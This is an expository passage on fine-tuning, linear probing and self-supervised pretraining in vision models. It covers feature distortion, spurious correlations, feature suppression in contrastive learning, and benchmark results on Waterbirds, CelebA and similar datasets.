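When a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$ ($x^\top u=0$), no training step changes its features $Bu$. But training also changes the classifier, which applies to all inputs. As the classifier adapts to the altered features of familiar inputs, it stops fitting the features of unfamiliar inputs, which have not changed.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the correct output is $20x_1+20x_2$, and the pretrained backbone computes one feature, $3x_1+3x_2$. This feature is perfect because multiplying it by 20/3 always gives the correct output. However, $x_2=0$ in every training input.

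Linear probing keeps the feature and finds $v=20/3$, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ raises both $v$ and the backbone's weight on $x_1$, which we can call $b_1$. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −9, so training stops at $v=4$ and $b_1=5$, where $vb_1=20$. The weight on $x_2$ is still 3. The network now computes

$$4\,(5x_1+3x_2)=20x_1+12x_2$$

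It is right on every training input, but at $x=(0,1)$ it outputs 12 instead of 20.

The general theorem assumes that the correct output is a linear function of $k$ features, $y=v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and that the pretrained backbone $B_0$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$. The training inputs span a subspace $S$ with fewer than $d-k$ dimensions, while the test inputs vary in every direction. The classifier starts from random or zero weights $v_0$. At every time $t$ during fine-tuning, the mean squared error on the test inputs then satisfies

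$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the test inputs vary in their least varied direction, and $w_\star$ is the correct rule written as weights on the input. The cosine measures how much the directions that the pretrained features respond to ($R_0$) overlap with those missing from the training data ($S^\perp$). The misalignment of the starting classifier is $\varphi^2=|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$.

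The bound holds at every $t$, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The bound also subtracts $\epsilon$, so when the pretrained features are poor, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem rules nothing out. Kumar and colleagues prove separately that fine-tuning does better than linear probing on familiar inputs when the pretrained features are imperfect, because fine-tuning can adjust the features to the task.

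The dependence on $\varphi$ suggests linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) as a remedy. Probing brings the classifier close to a good solution before the backbone starts to change, so the errors that drive $\Delta B$ are small. In the example, probing reaches zero training error, so fine-tuning afterward changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT works perfectly only for perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone would work equally well.

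### Accuracy on ten distribution shifts

They tested the prediction on real networks with ten pairs of training and test datasets. Most runs used a ResNet-50 pretrained with CLIP or with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, but the ImageNet runs used a CLIP ViT-B/16. Below, "familiar" means images from the training dataset that were not used in training, "FT" means full fine-tuning, and "LP" means linear probing. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

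| Training images | Unfamiliar test images | FT, familiar | LP, familiar | FT, unfamiliar | LP, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | new subtypes of each class | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | new subtypes of each class | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art, paintings | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
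| FMOW, North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (art, cartoons) | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |

On average, full fine-tuning was about two points more accurate than linear probing on familiar images (85.1% against 82.9%) and seven points less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59.3% against 66.2%). Among the unfamiliar test sets, it did better only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to reproduce the original collections closely. Much of the seven-point gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points. Linear probing led by 2.5 to 6 points on the other five.

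LP-FT had the highest average accuracy, 85.7% on familiar images and 68.9% on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues count it as matching or beating both alternatives on all ten shifts, including Entity-30, where it was 0.9 points behind linear probing, a gap within the margin of error.

Other tests support their account of the mechanism. Even when they used the unfamiliar test images to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. But when they replaced the MoCo-v2 backbone with a weaker one on Living-17, fine-tuning beat linear probing on unfamiliar images by 71% to 66%. One would expect this if fine-tuning does harm mainly when there are good features to spoil.

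### Poor extrapolation and dataset bias

None of the ten shifts is a standard test of a spurious correlation. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) address such correlations directly in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They distinguish two reasons a network can fail after deployment. It may extrapolate badly to inputs unlike any in its training data, such as night scenes after training on daylight photographs. Or it may have learned a bias, such as "cats are indoors", that causes errors when familiar kinds of input appear in different proportions. They argue that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

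Their theoretical model is a logistic regression with weights $w$, trained by gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ that may come from pretraining. The training inputs lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$. Gradients also lie in that subspace, so training ends at

$$\hat w=w^*_{\text{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The training data alone determine $w^*_{\text{ref}}$. The starting weights survive only in directions that the training data never use.

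Suppose a classifier has two cues, each coded +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The bird cue is correct for 90% of the training images and the background cue for 95%, the classes are equally common, and the cues err independently. Training then ends with a weight of $\log(0.90/0.10)\approx2.20$ on the bird cue and $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$ on the background cue, even if pretraining had put all the weight on the bird cue. The classifier therefore follows the background cue whenever the two disagree. If a third input, such as artificial light, is zero in every training image, training leaves its weight at its pretrained value.

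The theorem requires the training loss to have a minimum, but there is none when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly. Fine-tuned networks usually classify every Waterbirds training image correctly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* cites the known result that gradient descent on separable data tends towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the widest gap between the classes. This classifier doesn't depend on the starting weights either, so that part of the argument still holds.

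A more serious gap is that pretraining sets only the starting weights in the model, whereas in a real network it also supplies the features. If better pretraining made the bird cue right 99% of the time, its weight would rise to $\log(0.99/0.01)\approx4.60$. The prediction would then follow the bird whenever the two cues disagreed, even with the background as predictive as before. So the theorem rules out an effect from better starting weights on the same features, but leaves open whether a better backbone reduces reliance on a shortcut.

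### Pretrained and scratch-trained networks

Pretrained networks are usually more accurate on everything, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness. They trained a set of networks from scratch and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted images, $A_{\text{shift}}$, from accuracy on ordinary ones, $A_{\text{ref}}$. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

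$$\mathrm{ER}=A_{\text{shift}}-\Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ref}})+b\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which they use because accuracies fall closer to a straight line on that scale.

They compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that had other pretraining first. The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. None of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, but some had high effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch.

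To separate bias from extrapolation, they altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned two pretrained ViTs, CLIP and AugReg. Two of the alterations changed only proportions:

- Half the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint, while all test images had random tints.
- Half the classes supplied 20% of the training images but 80% of the test images.

The other two put something new in the test images, either a tint that no training image had or a vertical flip. The pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness when only the proportions changed, but substantial effective robustness when the test images contained something new.

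Results were similar on natural shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how likely each image in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R was to have come from ImageNet, then split each dataset into likely and unlikely images. Pretraining helped far more on the unlikely images in both datasets. However, only 162 of some 50,900 sketches counted as likely, so there is little evidence about that group.

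The contrast with the Waterbirds result, where pretraining raised a ResNet-50's ordinary WGA from 7% to 75%, is partly due to the measure. The network trained from scratch was also ten points less accurate on average, and effective robustness would subtract whatever gain that difference predicts. The strength of the correlation also matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find some effective robustness in pretrained networks when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. They suggest that with so few counterexamples, learning from them becomes a kind of extrapolation. The correlation in Waterbirds is even stronger, with only 56 waterbirds on land.

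CelebA fits their rule better. It has 1,387 images of blond men, and the pretrained and scratch-trained ResNet-50s had about the same average accuracy and differed by only seven points in ordinary WGA. The rule therefore seems reliable only where the network can learn the core feature from the target data.

If pretraining and debiasing fix different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMOW, which evaluates a network on later years and under-represented regions. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 and refitted its last layer with a version of DFR. Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness over ResNet-50s trained from scratch, and together they gave more. They corrected errors on mostly different test images, which is good evidence that they address different failures.

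### Sixty-four portraits against CelebA

A network that can extrapolate may be able to learn a task from a small dataset, provided the dataset is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on hair colour. They took 32 CelebA portraits of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each, changing blond hair to brown or black, or the reverse. A mask confined the changes to the hair. Age, face and hairstyle can't predict the label in the 64 images, because each portrait appears once with each hair colour.

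They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on these 64 images and compared it with the same network fine-tuned on CelebA, which has about 2,500 times as many training images. The CelebA version had hardly more effective robustness than networks trained from scratch. The 64-image version had high average accuracy and a WGA well above what that accuracy predicts, and it generalized to images of men even though it was trained only on images of women. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy.

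The 64 images are also more balanced than CelebA, with blond hair in half of them rather than 15%. This balance alone could raise accuracy on blond men. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 64 unedited portraits of women with the classes balanced, they also got a robust network, though editing worked better. Balance therefore probably explains a good part of the result. The experiment also used more than 64 images in total, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging over 32 such datasets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

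### What the two theories share

Both theories rely on the fact that gradient training changes a linear model only along directions present in the training inputs. Along other directions, the model keeps what it had from pretraining. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' single-layer model, this inherited part stays intact. Kumar and colleagues add a second layer, and a classifier fitted to the training inputs then rescales the inherited part, which causes the harm.

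Kumar and colleagues find that fine-tuning extrapolates worse than keeping the backbone frozen, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that it extrapolates better than training from scratch. These practical conclusions are compatible because the baselines differ, and a fine-tuned network can easily extrapolate worse than the first baseline and better than the second.

Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, but in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments it gave no extra protection against the tint bias or the change in class proportions. A likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a probe that has already learned the bias. A linear classifier fitted to biased data relies on the background even when the backbone is frozen, as the ordinary probes on DINOv2 did. Starting from CLIP's text-based classifier, which had never been fitted to the biased data,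 didn't help either, so full fine-tuning seems able to learn the bias from any starting point.

### Whether the fresh classifier hides the distortion

The readouts may hold steady or rise because a readout discards the classifier that causes the harm in the theorem. The bound applies only to a backbone paired with the classifier trained alongside it.

Refitting doesn't necessarily undo the distortion, though. In the two-dimensional example, fine-tuning left the feature $5x_1+3x_2$. Refitting $v$ by least squares on the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $v\approx4.71$ and outputs of about 23.5 and 14.1, when both should be 20. The total squared error falls only from 64 to 47, so about three quarters of it remains. With one feature, no choice of classifier can undo the distortion. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the regression has many more combinations in which to find one that works.

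Even so, the readout taken before fine-tuning also uses a fresh classifier. Refitting the classifier can hide damage that fine-tuning did to the features, but it can't by itself make the readout after fine-tuning better than the one before.

### Whether the test images are unfamiliar enough

The theorem also applies only to inputs outside the span of the training data, and Waterbirds test images may not be outside it. The correlation is absent from the test set, as *DDB* (2025) notes, but the test images contain the same kinds of bird and background as the training images, in different proportions.

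If an image were simply the sum of a bird and a background, even a missing group could lie within the span:

$$\text{waterbird on land}=\text{waterbird on water}+\text{landbird on land}-\text{landbird on water}$$

The 184 training images of landbirds on water would then be enough to make waterbirds on land familiar. The combination would be new only if both minority groups were missing.

The theorem's notion of an unfamiliar input can't be applied literally to the pixels of real photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and 4,795 training images can span only a small part of the space of such images. Almost any new photograph, even one of an ordinary scene, lies partly outside that span.

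Training on versions of Waterbirds without any minority images is a better test, and the results suggest that the bird features survive even then. The ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned on such data could still recognise birds against a plain grey background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) adds a small set of image pairs that teach the network which changes to ignore, and reports a WGA of 86.3% after training without minority images, 30 points above the best competing method. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) proposes a method for making CLIP features insensitive to backgrounds, and the method's WGA was nearly the same with and without minority images in training.

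Kumar and colleagues trained on satellite images from North America alone, and fine-tuning scored 4.6 points lower than linear probing on Africa and Europe. Izmailov and colleagues trained on satellite images from all regions, and fine-tuning improved the readout of every network. This contrast fits the idea that distorting pretrained features matters when a whole region is new, but two other differences could also explain it. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the classifier after fine-tuning, and Kumar and colleagues started from a backbone pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, which had better features for fine-tuning to damage.

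### Networks that are not linear

In the linear model, features in unfamiliar directions don't move at all. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of a ResNet-50 on Living-17, and found an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the familiar ones. Some movement is expected because the two kinds of image have much in common, but this result is still far from the linear model's. Under LP-FT, both distances were almost 20 times smaller.

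Recent work suggests that some of the theory's conclusions hold for nonlinear networks while others change. *TRACER* (2026) pretrained a small nonlinear image encoder on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colours predicted the label. Ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that keep the network close to its earlier state behaved as formulas from a linear model predicted. This network is much simpler than a ResNet-50, but the result shows that nonlinear layers don't automatically prevent the problem.

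Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain how fine-tuning might add a feature without spoiling the old ones. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In their model the correct output depends on $m+1$ features:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\max(0,\ x^\top w_i^\star)$$

The network has already learned $m$ of them in pretraining, and one spare unit starts with very small random weights. During fine-tuning, the output layer adapts much faster than the hidden layer.

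In this setting, the direction of each hidden unit turns at a rate proportional to $1/\|w_i(0)\|^2$, where $\|w_i(0)\|$ is the unit's initial size. For the same gradient, a unit a hundredth the size of the others turns 10,000 times as fast. The spare unit therefore learns the missing feature while the pretrained units barely move. The number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension $d$ and doesn't depend on $m$. Training from a random start would need more examples than this.

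LP-FT doesn't reach zero error in this model. The probe sets the output weights while a feature is still missing, so the weights on the old features compensate for it and are wrong once the new feature appears. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee for LP-FT assumed that no feature was missing.

This is a plausible account of the gains on satellite images and sentence pairs, where pretraining had supplied only part of what the task requires. But the proof assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features and an extreme difference in learning speed, and the data contain no spurious correlation. The theorem does not establish whether the spare unit would learn a bird or a background if it could learn either. Ordinary fine-tuning often updates all layers at the same rate, which Boursier and Flammarion note can substantially alter the pretrained features.

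*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) tested whether models rely on an easy or a harder feature, using synthetic "domino" images that join two pictures, both of which predict the label. Fully fine-tuned models were especially prone to rely on the easier picture. Linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features frozen, was the most resistant method when that picture matched the label in 99% or 100% of the training images. When the correlation was weaker, training a suitable linear probe and then changing the features somewhat worked better than keeping them frozen. These scores come from classifiers trained on the biased data, so they don't show whether fine-tuning erased the harder feature or gave it less weight.

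### Why the gains differ between datasets

The quality of the starting features probably explains the size of the gains better than any of these three considerations, and it was already a condition of Kumar and colleagues' theorem. Fine-tuning adds little when the features are good, as in the ConvNeXt-Large on Waterbirds, but can add a great deal when they are poor, as in BERT on MultiNLI. The weaker backbone on Living-17 followed the same pattern, without any refit on balanced data.

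The refit and the familiar test images then explain why a loss rarely appears where the starting features were already good. Under the theory, a loss was most likely for the Waterbirds ConvNeXt, but its test images contained no new kinds of bird or background. A harder test would exclude whole types of background, such as forests, from both the fine-tuning data and the balanced refit, then compare readouts on those backgrounds before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning distorts features as the theorem describes, the readout should score lower after fine-tuning.

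## Self-supervised training on data that already contain the correlation

The self-supervised backbones discussed so far learned from ImageNet or another broad collection. The same methods can also train a network on the target data. A hospital might do this if it has many unlabelled scans but no suitable public backbone. The network then trains without labels, but still on images in which the core and spurious features are correlated.

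The choice of pretraining images makes a large difference. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used SimSiam, which trains a network to give two altered copies of an image matching features without comparing different images. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet had a readout WGA of 84.4%, while one trained from random weights on CelebA had 77.5%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 79.3% and 48.3%, although the second network was a smaller ResNet-18. ImageNet is also larger and more varied than either dataset, so these gaps don't measure the harm done by the correlation. But they do show that the good results of SimCLR, DINO and Barlow Twins after ImageNet pretraining are weak evidence of how well the same methods work when trained on biased data.

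### Features that a label makes redundant

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* that training without labels should help a network keep core features. If two features predict the label equally well, a supervised network can minimise its loss with either one, and learning the other would not reduce the loss further. A self-supervised objective depends on the content of the image, so a feature can still be useful even when it doesn't improve label prediction.

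Shi and colleagues' clearest test uses MNIST-CIFAR, whose images join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training images, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane. The digit is much easier to recognise, so a supervised network can learn to predict the label from the digit alone. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on these images, froze the networks, and fitted a readout to identify the vehicle in new images that paired digits and vehicles at random.

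They compared supervised training with three self-supervised methods and four kinds of autoencoder. The self-supervised methods were SimCLR, which compares different images, and SimSiam and BYOL, which do not. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Readout accuracy for the vehicle, which would be 50% by guessing, averaged 86.1% for the self-supervised methods, 79.9% for the autoencoders and 51.5% for supervised training.

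When Shi and colleagues fitted the classifier on the original correlated images, it failed to identify the vehicle reliably. Its accuracy was about 51% for all three kinds of backbone training.

The supervised result agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' result on composite images, where the network failed to learn the vehicles only when the digit always matched the label. Experiments in which the correlation has no exceptions may therefore exaggerate the advantage of training without labels.

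### Weaker correlations and real images

Shi and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation in CdSprites, simple drawings in which the colour of a shape can predict whether it is an oval, a heart or a square. With a complete correlation, the readout for shape was 82.7% accurate after self-supervised training and 44.0% after supervised training. With correlation coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the readout was perfect after both kinds of training. The autoencoders stayed at around 50% at every correlation strength, so the correlation did not cause their low accuracy.

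They then used two collections of real images from the WILDS benchmark. Camelyon17 has microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer. WILDS-FMOW is the satellite collection described earlier. To control the correlation, they selected images so that the hospital or world region predicted the label. In the most extreme version of Camelyon17, two hospitals supplied only healthy tissue and a third supplied only tumours.

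The table gives readout accuracy in per cent, averaged over the methods of each kind. The WILDS-FMOW figures are for the worst region, and the others are average accuracies. A correlation of 1 means there were no counterexamples.

| Dataset | Correlation in training | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, vehicle | 1 | 86.1 | 79.9 | 51.5 |
| CdSprites, shape | 1 | 82.7 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
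| Camelyon17 | as collected | 89.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.5 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 81.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 1 | 80.9 | 83.1 | 73.4 |
| WILDS-FMOW | as collected | 29.6 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
| WILDS-FMOW | 0.5 | 30.0 | 20.5 | 32.3 |
| WILDS-FMOW | 1 | 26.9 | 18.3 | 25.7 |

The last two rows for each real dataset have the same number of training images, so they are the fairest comparison. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 1 cost supervised training 8.1 points on Camelyon17 and 6.6 on WILDS-FMOW. It cost the self-supervised methods 4.8 and 3.1. This supports the argument, but the advantage is far smaller than on MNIST-CIFAR. At a correlation of 1, supervised training trails by 7.5 points on Camelyon17 and by only 1.2 on WILDS-FMOW. (The text of the paper puts these gaps at 10 and 2 points, which doesn't match its tables.)

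The averages also combine methods with very different results. On the most biased version of Camelyon17, SimCLR reached 85.8%, but BYOL reached 74.8%, barely above the supervised network's 73.4%. The BYOL and supervised scores both had standard deviations of five points or more.

Shi and colleagues also rely partly on a second measure, shift sensitivity, which is accuracy on images like the training data minus readout accuracy on the shifted images. They treat lower values as better. On the original WILDS-FMOW, shift sensitivity was 37.7 points for supervised training and 9.1 for the self-supervised methods. Adding these to the readout accuracies gives about 73% and 39% on images like the training data. The supervised network was more accurate on both kinds of images, and its shift sensitivity was higher because its accuracy on familiar images was so much higher. A network that learned nothing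 would have a shift sensitivity of zero, so the measure is a poor guide to which backbone kept more of the core feature.

### How an easy feature can satisfy a contrastive objective

The case against self-supervision on biased data starts from a gap in Shi and colleagues' argument. An objective that depends on the image doesn't necessarily require a network to encode everything in the image. For a batch of $n$ images, let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the features of SimCLR's two altered copies of one image. The loss for copy $i$ is

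$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number. The loss is low when a copy resembles its partner much more than it resembles the other $2n-2$ copies in the batch.

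Suppose a batch contains four bird photographs, each with a different landscape, and $\tau=0.1$. If the network encodes only the landscape, so that two copies of one photograph have a similarity of 1 and copies of different photographs have a similarity of 0, the loss is $\log(1+6e^{-10})\approx0.0003$. Learning about the birds could hardly lower it.

If two of the photographs show the same lake and the other two show the same field, a network that encodes only the landscape can't tell the two lake photographs apart, and the loss rises to $\log(3+4e^{-10})\approx1.10$. If the network gives equal weight to the bird and the landscape, photographs of different birds on the same lake have a similarity of 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.014. How much encoding the bird lowers the loss therefore depends on whether the landscape alone identifies the photograph.

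Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021). They assumed independent, evenly spread features and a very large number of comparison images. They showed that, for any one feature, some network reaches the lowest possible loss while encoding the feature, and another reaches the same loss while discarding it. Training for longer or optimising better therefore can't guarantee that a network keeps the feature. Discarding a feature in this way is called feature suppression.

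Networks with lower losses can even have worse features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks with SimCLR on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture. The networks with lower losses had better readouts for colour but worse ones for shape and texture. Similarly, among seven networks trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with lower losses recognised the digit better and the object worse.

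### Large digits, small digits and random numbers

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured suppression as they made one feature more prominent. They placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images, then fitted a readout to classify the small digit when it was shown alone. The table gives the readout's accuracy in per cent.

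| Width of the larger digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

With the larger digit at full size and the higher temperature, the network encoded the small digit little better than an untrained network did, while its readout accuracy for the large digit stayed above 98%. The supervised network learned both digits, presumably because its labels covered both, so this experiment doesn't show what a supervised network would learn from a label that one digit predicts.

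Chen and colleagues overlaid digits on ImageNet photographs. After self-supervised training, readout accuracy for the photographed object fell sharply as they used more distinct digits, while supervised training with the ImageNet labels was almost unaffected. We would expect this drop from the small example above, because a larger set of digits makes it easier to identify each photograph by its digit.

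Their most extreme test attached a random number to each image as extra channels, which were identical in both altered copies. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the photograph completely. Fifteen bits can represent 32,768 numbers, so an image in a batch of 1,024 has only about a 3% chance of sharing its number with another. Larger batches would make such matches more common, but each additional bit would require doubling the batch, and at 30 bits the batch would need more than a billion images.

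The digits and random numbers in these experiments don't predict what else is in the picture. Feature suppression therefore doesn't require a spurious correlation, and balancing the groups wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

The results on the digit-and-photograph images also count against Shi and colleagues' explanation for their disagreement with Robinson and colleagues. Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the readout, because Robinson and colleagues did not refit the classifier on data without the correlation. But the digit in these images was chosen at random, so the classifier had no correlation to learn, and the poor readouts must have come from the features.

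### Changing which features survive

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images count in the loss. At $\tau=0.5$, a different image with a similarity of 0.5 contributes $e^{1}\approx2.7$ times as much to the sum in the loss as one with a similarity of 0. At $\tau=0.05$, it contributes $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as much. If the network has encoded only the landscape, the most similar images are other photographs of the same kind of landscape, so the network has to use something else to separate them.

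Robinson and colleagues found that lowering the temperature improved the readouts for shape and texture but worsened the readout for colour. Selecting similar images for comparison had the same effect. They proved that in the extreme case, where every comparison image shares a feature with the original, minimising the loss discards that feature because it can't help to distinguish the images.

Their remedy makes the task harder without holding any one feature constant. It lowers the similarity between matching copies by a small amount $\varepsilon$, raises the similarity to every other image by $\varepsilon$, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. The network then has to find additional differences between images to restore the gap between the two similarities. On the synthetic images, the readouts for colour, shape and texture all improved. The gains on real photographs were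 modest, with accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rising from 80.4% to 81.1%.

Another option is to add an autoencoder's task, reconstructing the image, to contrastive training. Chen and colleagues found that random numbers affected contrastive training much more than they affected a variational autoencoder, which also learns a probability distribution over its compressed features. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that an added reconstruction loss can reduce suppression but requires too much computing for training on the scale of CLIP. It may also be only a partial solution, since Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which the combination protected some features and harmed others.

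### Which solution training finds

When both good and bad solutions minimise a loss, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in a linear network in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* Gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, so they modelled its result as the loss-minimising solution with the smallest weights. They proved that this solution suppresses features when the network produces too few output features, or when the image alterations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. In the second case, adding output features doesn't prevent the suppression.

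Labels can also remove information. Supervised contrastive learning brings together the features of all images in a class instead of two copies of one image. In a simulation by Xue and colleagues, the network first separated the subclasses within each class and later merged them. They proved that a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised losses avoids both problems in their linear setting. The proof assumes that every combination of features is equally common, so it doesn't show that the combined loss would work under a strong spurious correlation.

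### Crops that connect birds through their backgrounds

Hamidieh and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the standard benchmarks. Random cropping often removes part of the object. A crop of a waterbird photograph may show only water, and so may a crop of a landbird photograph taken on a lake. Training pulls each of these similar crops towards the other copies of its own photograph, which indirectly pulls the two kinds of bird together. Crops could also connect two photographs of the same species this way, but only if they preserve the bird more often than the background.

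To estimate how often this happens, they trained linear classifiers on CLIP features to tell pairs of groups apart, then measured the error on altered images. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups with the same background and different birds, and 11.2% for groups with the same bird type and different backgrounds. On CelebA, it was 10.4% for groups that shared a gender and 3.7% for groups that shared a hair colour. On MetaShift and a coloured-digit dataset, groups that shared the spurious feature were also harder to tell apart than groups that shared the core feature.

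A classifier may confuse a waterbird with a landbird because cropping removed the bird, or because CLIP features separate birds less well than landscapes even in complete photographs. These error rates combine both effects, and telling them apart would require error rates on unaltered images.

Hamidieh and colleagues worked out the consequences for a simplified dataset with four groups of equal size. Let $w_0$ be the strength of the connection between images in the same group, $w_s$ between groups that share only a background, $w_c$ between groups that share only a type of bird, and $w_o$ between groups that share neither. They used a version of the contrastive loss for which the best features come from the principal directions of this network of connections. The strengths of the background and bird directions are

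$$\lambda_s=w_0+w_s-w_c-w_o,\qquad \lambda_c=w_0+w_c-w_s-w_o$$

The trained features encode the background as $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_s}$ and the bird as $\pm\sqrt{\lambda_c}$. The background values are larger in magnitude whenever $w_s$ exceeds $w_c$, even though all four groups are equally common.

The Waterbirds error rates give a rough estimate of this effect's size. Two samples from the same group are indistinguishable, so their error rate would be 50%, and the rate for groups that share neither feature was 7.8%. These numbers give $\lambda_s=56.3$ and $\lambda_c=28.1$, so the background feature would be about 1.4 times as large as the bird feature.

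Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier would then rely on the background. That is plausible if the classifier also trains on biased data, because a larger feature needs smaller weights. With balanced data, however, the background doesn't help to predict the bird, and the classifier can give the background no weight, however large that feature is. The calculation therefore explains a low ordinary WGA better than a low readout WGA. The bird disappears from the features only if the network has too few outputs to include the weaker direction, which resembles the first of Xue and colleagues' two situations.

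### Resampling and pruning

The readouts from real networks were nonetheless poor. Hamidieh and colleagues trained ResNets with SimSiam on five biased datasets, then fitted a linear classifier on balanced images. Spurious CIFAR-10 adds coloured lines to small photographs, and the lines predict the class. In Coloured MNIST, the colour of a digit predicts its class. The table gives the readouts' worst-group accuracy (WGA) in per cent. The last column is the mean of the five best settings of a remedy described below.

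| Training data | Supervised | SimSiam | SimSiam with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.7 | 77.5 | 81.8 |
| Coloured MNIST | 94.9 | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| MetaShift | 83.5 | 42.3 | 60.3 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 43.4 | 54.6 |
| Waterbirds | 41.1 | 48.3 | 51.9 |

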